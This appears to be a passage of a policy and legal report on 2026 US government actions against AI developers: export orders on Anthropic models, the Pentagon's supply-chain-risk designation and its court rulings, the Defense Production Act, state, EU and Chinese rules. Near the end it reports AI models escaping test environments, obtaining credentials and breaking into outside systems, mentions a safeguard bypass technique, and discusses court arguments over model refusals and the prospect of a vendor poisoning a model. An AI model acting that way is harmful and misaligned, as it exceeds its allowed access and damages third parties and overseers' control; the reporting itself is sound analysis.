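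- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases
- to inform the government of malicious activity

Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The letter does not define a breach or provide for a hearing or an appeal.

Anthropic described its part of the agreement in more detail. It had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often. It promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, prompt reports of serious bypasses and a large amount of computing power for joint research. Some of this built on work it had been doing with US agencies for nearly two years.

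Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic is reporting CAISI's view correctly, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick acted. Strong safeguards can still have one serious gap, but such a gap would be a better reason for a quick repair than for a worldwide shutdown.

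The government compromised by accepting safeguards that somebody may eventually bypass, and Anthropic by tightening a product it already thought was safe enough. But only Anthropic has to worry that the other side will reopen the matter. In September, Lutnick told Axios that he trusted the company: "They've done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026).

### How much control the order gave the government

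The order worked quickly because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that software is a poor target for export controls because they can function only where physical chokepoints exist. That is true of open-weight models such as Kimi K2.7, since the US government cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, but not of a model that customers can reach only through the developer's servers.

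The controls were also badly targeted. Lutnick restricted foreigners, but American hospitals, banks and security teams lost the models too. Officials may not have minded much at first, because they had spent the afternoon asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 altogether. Export law would not normally let them stop an American company from serving American customers, but the rule on foreign nationals had that effect.

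Commerce could stop the models, but only Anthropic's engineers could repair them by building a new classifier, which CAISI could test. The government also had reasons to settle, since a long ban would have damaged confidence in American AI products and kept a useful defensive tool from the organisations it wanted to protect.

The threat of another letter may matter more than the 18-day ban. One person familiar with the matter described it to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". At the House hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next company cooperate with a voluntary system. Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global. He resisted calls for more rulemaking, saying he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

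On June 26, the day of the second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request and called this a short-term step.

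## How the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and what the courts allowed

Before the June 12 order stopped Anthropic from serving its customers, the company had a dispute with one of them, the Pentagon. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's terms of use, took its business elsewhere, and declared the company a risk to national security. Two federal courts have ruled on whether it could make that declaration, and they reached opposite results.

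### Two prohibitions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes fairly permissive terms. Officials could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning weapons that kill without a human decision.

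The Pentagon accepted these two prohibitions for about two years. In that time it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil and the Pentagon asked for the right to put it to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

Amodei explained his reasons in emails to Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon. He thought Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that Congress did not have in mind when it wrote the existing laws. A government has more reason to defer to a supplier's warning about its own product than to its political judgment about what the law ought to forbid.

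On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*, a paper from the American think tank AEI, also traces the dispute to a US raid in Caracas, which gave Anthropic's staff good reason to wonder whether the military had used Claude. Michael later told the court that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of the company's technology in a military operation. Lin's order does not name the operation. Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it.

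Michael's second complaint was about a meeting on December 4, 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a prohibition. Anthropic probably meant this as a concession, but to an officer in the middle of an operation, having to phone a supplier for permission would look much like giving the supplier a veto.

### From an ultimatum to a designation

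Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the department would be treating Claude as both dangerous and indispensable.

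Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then posted that he was directing his department to designate the company, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

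The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memo on March 2 setting out the risk, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. Anthropic received two letters the next day, each citing a different law. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeals court's chronology, dates this order to March 6.)

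### How long it took to replace Claude

The 180 days ran out on September 1, before the Pentagon had finished replacing Claude. If it finished at the end of September, as Michael forecast, the replacement took almost seven months. OpenAI and xAI had agreed terms before the removal order, and a government without such alternatives would need longer.

The Pentagon still depended on Anthropic during those months, despite having condemned it. Hegseth's post required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful, though Amodei had already offered to assist with the transition. Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* reports that Claude stayed in use on classified systems during the war in Iran, while defence contractors were already switching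 to other suppliers. Outside defence, one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

OpenAI announced its agreement for classified work within hours of Hegseth's post. It negotiated limits on how the military could use its models, but those limits "leave room for interpretation", according to *U.S. Dept. of War Dismisses Anthropic, Embraces OpenAI*. The blogger thezvi writes in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk* that OpenAI said it had the same red lines as Anthropic but seems to have accepted wording that Anthropic had rejected as meaningless. He thinks OpenAI regards anything that would cross those lines as already illegal.

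If he is right, the two companies disagreed mainly about who decides. A limit that follows the law changes when Congress amends the law or government lawyers reinterpret it, while Anthropic's prohibitions would have stayed the same. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei, who had just lost the work to OpenAI, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Hegseth's January instruction presumably required every later supplier to accept "any lawful use".

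### The California case

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Congress requires challenges under each to go to a different court. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by Wiley, a law firm that advises government contractors, follows both cases.

The first law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems used for national security. Congress passed it in 2010 amid concern about foreign components in military equipment. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage such a system, "maliciously introduce" an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it.

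On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked this designation and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted on February 27. SiliconANGLE reported that she rejected what she called the "Orwellian notion" that disagreeing with the government could make an American company a potential saboteur. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The main exception was an argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, which she thought the company had not proved.

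Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its conditions openly in a negotiation. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters to the committees did not discuss any. The department's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

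He warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The government did not contradict Anthropic's evidence that it cannot do this. Once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot see what users type, alter the model or switch it off. A new version has to pass the Pentagon's tests before it replaces the old one. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could try that. Anthropic differed from them in that officials no longer trusted it, and they had given its public criticism as a reason.

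Lin based her finding of retaliation on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions, but the government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without them. The evidence of motive included Hegseth's accusations of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo complaining of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Michael's email of March 4 is the most damaging evidence because it shows him trying to sign a contract with Anthropic, which an official who really feared sabotage by the company would be unlikely to do. By April, the White House was also discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos.

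The government's strongest answer to the retaliation claim was that it would have acted even if Anthropic had refused privately. Hegseth had named the penalty on February 24, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and had tied it to the contract terms. Lin replied that newspapers were already covering the dispute by then, and that the same restrictions had raised no concerns for two years. She also read one of the government's filings as conceding that Anthropic could not have avoided the penalty by accepting the terms. This is the least convincing part of her opinion, because Hegseth's ultimatum had offered Anthropic that option. But her reading of section 3252 does not depend on the government's motive, so it would defeat the designation even if a higher court disagreed with her about retaliation.

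She also found that Anthropic had a right to see the case against it and reply before the government acted. The company learned of Michael's memo only after it sued.

### The Washington case

The second letter cited 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under this law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Its definition of a supply-chain risk is similar to the one in the law cited in the first letter, but wider. It covers acts by "any person", not only an adversary, and adds "otherwise manipulate" to sabotage and malicious functions.

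The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused on April 8 to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. They did not decide which side was right about the law.

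At the hearing on May 19, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said Anthropic wanted "an operational veto" and might have built restrictions into Claude that the government did not know about. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a government that dislikes the model can choose not to buy it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government".

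The appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, began with the fact that Anthropic trains and configures Claude to refuse certain tasks. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Katsas then asked whether such restrictions could count as manipulating a system to deny its use.

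He concluded that they could. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that he read "manipulate" as arranging or controlling something skilfully, and "deny" as declining to allow it. Neither word requires a bad motive, so the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Once the law covered the risk, Katsas thought judges should largely defer to the defence secretary on how serious it was. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that he wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing an operation to fail.

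This is a better argument than the one in Michael's memo. A model can refuse an order on a classified network even if Anthropic has no access to it, because the tendency to refuse is part of the model. But the evidence that such refusals had caused the military trouble is weak. The incident the government cited repeatedly in California happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with officials to fix it. The Pentagon also tests each model before using it. Other companies train their models to refuse some requests too, so Katsas's reasoning could also apply to the products that replaced Claude.

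The majority also found no retaliation. It concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported regulating AI. Lin had concluded that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for refusing in public. The majority found the process fair because Anthropic had received prompt notice and a chance to contest the exclusion, whereas Lin had wanted the company to have that chance beforehand.

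In her dissent, Henderson argued that Congress had written the 2018 law against "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable is "not only a risk but a certainty". CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, fears that ordinary licence terms could now expose its members to the same treatment.

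The history of both laws supports Henderson, since the Council on Foreign Relations names Huawei, ZTE and Kaspersky as the sort of foreign companies they were meant for. The wording is less decisive. "Sabotage" and "maliciously" suggest that Congress had hostile acts in mind throughout, but "any person" is broad, and a company can extract data from a system without meaning any harm.

### What is still in force

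Lin struck down one exclusion, but her ruling did not bring Claude back to the Pentagon. Her order left the department free to choose other suppliers, and the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate exclusion that applies regardless of her ruling.

| Government action | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Choosing another supplier for the Pentagon | Lawful, and Anthropic does not dispute it |
| Excluding Claude from Pentagon systems under section 4713, including through contractors | Upheld on September 25; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
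| Excluding Anthropic under section 3252 | Struck down on August 27 |
| Trump's ban on use by every federal agency | Lin barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic | Struck down; the government conceded that no statute allowed it |

Michael was therefore right in practice when he said, after a ruling by Lin, that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*). Civilian agencies are in a different position because the General Services Administration restored Anthropic's products to its buying lists in April, soon after Lin's first order.

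On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant it. The prediction is based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. That is a small sample, and full courts rarely agree to rehear cases. In California, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling.

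Even a complete victory would only restore Anthropic's right to compete for defence work. The Pentagon has already moved Anthropic's previous work to other companies.

### Declining to buy and punishing a supplier

The government's strongest argument is about democracy. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress decides what those forces may lawfully do. A supplier that forbids lawful uses replaces their judgment with its own, and voters cannot remove it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a moderate version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but he worries about a supplier that stays inside a critical military system and keeps control over how the military may use it. The institute's earlier article,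 *In Claude We Trust?*, adds that a company worried about surveillance should take its concerns to Congress.

That is good advice, but Congress can take years to act, and until it does, "lawful" often means whatever the executive's own lawyers conclude. Anthropic's terms barred the government from only two uses of Claude, leaving it free to turn to other suppliers, which it did.

Anthropic's strongest argument starts from a point Thayer accepts, that a company may decline the government's business. Anthropic argues that a company that declines should lose only that business. Trump and Hegseth went much further by trying to cut Anthropic off from civilian agencies and from the private customers it shared with the military, and by labelling it a danger to the country. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, many times the $200 million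 ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. More than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm.

Penalties of that size may well lead other suppliers to keep doubts about their products to themselves. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Claude was not ready to control weapons, which a military would want to know. Thirty-eight employees of leading AI companies told Lin's court that the government's actions would discourage experts from speaking openly about such risks.

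The exclusion that survived is the hardest part to classify. If the Pentagon stops buying Claude but a contractor builds it into targeting software, the Pentagon still faces the same restrictions. The government made this point in California, and it is a fair reason for going beyond a refusal to buy. But Lin noted that Michael's memo never mentioned it and that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with risky subcontractors. The government's lawyers said in March that the Pentagon could tell contractors not to use Claude on a particular system without relying on section 3252. That instruction would have protected the system without calling Anthropic a threat to national security.

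A defence spending bill under discussion in Congress in July would forbid the government to designate an American company under section 3252 for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). The bill would also have to cover the 2018 law, on which the Pentagon won, to protect a company in Anthropic's position.

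## Other state powers over AI developers and their limits

Export controls take a model off the market, and supply-chain exclusion ends a supplier's contracts. A government may also want to compel a company to do what it has refused to do, or to replace the company by doing the work itself. American law gives the government many powers to stop a company's activity but fewer to compel action, and no statute can give a government the skill to train a frontier model.

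### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is the main American law for making a company work for the government. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, with steel mills and tank factories in mind. Title I lets the president give companies orders, Title III lets him pay them to expand production, and Title VII lets him demand information.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two powers in Title I of the act. The milder one, which the government uses routinely, requires a company to fill government orders for something it already sells before other orders, so Anthropic would have to serve the Pentagon before its other customers. The stronger power lets the president make a company accept a contract, and "allocate" materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Officials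 used this power to ration copper and aluminium in the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but the limits of the power are largely untested. A company that disobeys faces criminal penalties.

The president can issue orders under the Defense Production Act (DPA) on broad grounds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), he must consider an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". He must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing real hardship in the civilian market.

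Hegseth threatened to use this law against Anthropic in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported the threat the same day, citing unnamed people, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later recorded it as an undisputed fact. He never carried it out. By February 27 the administration had apparently chosen the supply-chain-risk designation instead, according to Lawfare.

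Whether an order would have survived in court depends on what it demanded. If Hegseth had asked for Claude without the two contractual prohibitions, the government could have argued that it wanted the same product on different terms. Anthropic could have replied that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone, and the regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favours the government here. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the prohibitions, which also supports the government's argument because dropping them would have left the model unchanged.

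An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would have been harder to defend. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the act does not clearly require companies to make one. Rozenshtein compares such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help unlock iPhones, one of which a magistrate judge in New York rejected. The FBI was relying on a weaker law, but judges might be just as reluctant to make a company build something it objects to. Anthropic could also have argued that its training choices are a form of speech, a question American courts have not settled. Although retraining would have been the hardest change to compel, it was also the one the government had most reason to want, given that the D.C. Circuit later upheld the Pentagon's exclusion largely because of Claude's trained refusals.

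Hegseth had also weakened any claim of scarcity by telling Amodei at the same meeting that the Pentagon had many other vendors.

President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act on AI developers, but only to get information. His October 2023 order used Title VII of the act to require reports on the training of the most powerful models. Three months later, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that companies would begin sending the government their safety test results. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

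A threat can also work without an order. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former military appeals judge: "Sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage". In November 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that Hegseth and other officials had discussed using the act, a law about production, to press Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. An unnamed official said the law could force Nvidia to move production to military projects, at the expense of its profits. The Pentagon replied that the discussions "never happened" (Cook 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). The *Post* relied on three unnamed sources, so the matter is unresolved.

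Most of the act was due to expire on September 30, 2026. The administration was still using it in October, when it announced funding to increase oil refining, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This would be a modest limit, because the president declares national emergencies himself.

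### Emergency powers and secrecy orders

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president freeze foreign-owned property and block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. He must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. He cannot use the act to make an American company produce anything.

Presidents have used this law on AI developers indirectly. Biden invoked it in 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese technology, and since January 2025 the resulting Treasury rule has barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies developing models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. No president is publicly known to have used it to shut down an American frontier model. In principle, a president could try to block a company's dealings with foreign customers, which would have much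 the same effect as the June 12 order.

Such an order would run into an exception for "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied on it in 2020 to block Trump's attempt to ban TikTok, and an AI company would argue that it covers a model's answers. The Supreme Court also struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that judges distrust claims of vast power based on ambiguous wording.

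Patent secrecy orders are older and much narrower. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defence agency can tell the Patent Office that publishing an invention would endanger national security. The office then withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret, for a year at a time. The inventor can claim compensation, but disobeying the order can mean up to two years in prison. Around 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years.

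In an early case from 1978, the Patent Office, at the NSA's request, imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin. He and his university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within months.

An order of this kind requires a patent application, so it was poorly suited to keeping the cryptographic findings of December 2026 secret. A company that finds a weakness in a cipher has little reason to apply for a patent, and American law does not normally allow patents on pure mathematics. This may help explain why the NSA reportedly asked the companies to pause their research instead of ordering them to. No secrecy order against a frontier AI company has become public, but that is weak evidence that none exists, because a recipient would have to be careful about what it disclosed.

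### Chips as a way to reach Chinese developers

The US government can restrict a Chinese AI company's access to the chips it needs, even though it cannot give the company orders. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Since November 2023 the requirement has also applied to companies headquartered in those countries, wherever they operate. The Commerce Department confirmed on May 31, 2026 that this rule still applied, after a policy change had left some doubt (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

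This left a gap, because a Chinese developer could rent time on chips in a third country's data centre without owning or importing any. The rule of November 19, 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that exporters now also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. American-owned buyers in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.

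The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule brings remote access into line with existing limits on shipments. In the press release, the bureau also makes the unusual admission that it wrote the rule "at the direction of the Department of Treasury and the National Security Council", although the wording literally credits those two bodies with writing it as well.

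The November rule has a firmer legal basis than the June 12 order because it controls what data centres may do with physical chips, so the bureau does not have to argue that using a computer remotely is itself an export. The same approach can also cover models trained on the chips. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes conditions on chip licences for China that require businesses renting out computing power to screen their remote users. The conditions also bar anyone not named in the licence application from receiving weights trained on the chips, unless the bureau agrees.

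It is too early to measure the effect of the November rule. *The Business Times* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing power. Such a loss would not affect models the company had already released.

### California, New York and Illinois

American states can require large developers to disclose how they handle risk, but they cannot control exports or military contracts. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report critical safety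 incidents and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect in 2027 and is the first state law to require yearly independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws can compel a company to disclose its plans and keep to them, but they do not require it to get a state's permission before releasing a model. SB 53 also defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer that learns to train a stronger model with less computing power could fall below that threshold even though its model is no safer.

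Only California's law had been in force long enough for anyone to test it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards promised in the company's own framework. OpenAI denied this and said the group had misread the framework. The dispute shows how such a law could work, since outsiders can check a company's conduct against its published promises, although the group's accusation was not an enforcement action.

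President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge US state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. In *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025) expect the order itself to face legal hurdles. AI companies still have to comply with the state laws until a judge or Congress acts.

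### The European Union

The European Union has stronger formal powers than any American state, although none of the three leading companies has its headquarters there. Its AI Act applies to developers that put general-purpose models on the European market. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

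At OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion, the maximum fine would be:

$50 billion × 0.03 = $1.5 billion

The actual limit would depend on turnover in the previous financial year, when the company was much smaller. Even $1.5 billion is less than OpenAI would lose if all its sales stopped for 18 days, so restricting market access is potentially the heavier penalty.

The first big test may concern AI agents that escaped from test environments. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated environment, had obtained credentials and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski blame OpenAI for reducing the safeguards and failing to isolate the environment properly, and they object to saying that the models went rogue. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents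 in which its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests that a configuration error had connected to the internet.

According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models. It had not opened a formal case or imposed a fine when Bloomberg's report appeared.

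The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers argue these tests were research and therefore outside the act. The act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. But the exemption would not obviously cover tests on a model already on sale, and it excludes "testing in real world conditions". The companies can reply that they did not intend to test anything in the real world. The wording leaves room for that argument, though it would be odd if setting up a test badly gave legal protection to a developer whose model broke into another company's systems.

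Woodward and Rogoyski think regulators focus too much on the terms on which a company releases a model and too little on how people deploy and contain it. If the Commission opens its cases, it could use them to correct that.

### China

China has gone further than the United States or the EU in requiring official approval before release. Rules in force since August 2023 require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Generated content must also uphold "core socialist values".

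The Chinese government has also intervened in the sale of an AI company. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, which makes AI agents, reportedly for $2 billion or more. Manus had moved from China to Singapore, but Chinese regulators still reviewed the purchase, and in April 2026 the state planning agency prohibited it and told the parties to undo it. The agency announced the decision itself, so this is the best-documented case of the state directing an AI company. Manus builds its products largely on other companies' models, so the case is weaker evidence of how the state would treat a frontier developer such as DeepSeek or Moonshot.

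Control over staff is less well documented. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. *The Information* reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely because its parent company was holding their passports. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, but they are consistent with each other and with the government's treatment of other sensitive industries.

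The Chinese government also influences which chips companies buy. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A month earlier, the newspaper had reported that officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Technical problems persisted even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training.

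A Chinese company in this position has no realistic prospect of suing the government and winning, as Anthropic did in San Francisco.

### What courts can void

An AI company challenging a US government order usually starts by arguing from the statute, and Anthropic's strongest argument in California was that Hegseth had misread a statute. A company can also argue that the order is unconstitutional. The case people most often cite for this is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, in which a mathematician challenged export controls on encryption.

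Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish it, and he sued in 1995. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him, 2–1. The majority held that programmers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, so the First Amendment protects it. It found the licensing rules unconstitutional because they gave officials too much discretion over what scientists could publish, with no firm deadline and no proper review by a judge.

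The decision is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because the court withdrew the opinion later that year so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the case ended without a final ruling on them. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), however, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

How far the reasoning extends to AI is also uncertain. People can learn an idea by reading source code, but they can't read a model's weights in the same way. Anthropic's published research on HAWK resembles Bernstein's work much more closely than Fable 5 does, so the government would probably have found it harder to ban that paper than to restrict the model that helped produce it.

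### What nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no court or ministry can get every copy back. This limit matters more as open-weight models improve, and Moonshot tested it in July 2026 with Kimi K3.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to release the weights by July 27. Between those dates, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI published the results of two tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which UK AISI had also used to test Mythos Preview.

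| Measure | GLM-5.2 (previous best open-weight model) | Kimi K3 | Most capable US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws on which the model could run any code it liked | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | Not stated | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

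Kimi K3 was therefore well behind the leading American models, most clearly on the attacks that give a hacker full control. But it completed the network attack once, and UK AISI and CAISI took this as evidence that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gives it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

The testers called the results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and they based the model's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, so that estimate is less certain than those for other models. The simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise actions that would have set off alarms, and was deliberately built with a route to the end.

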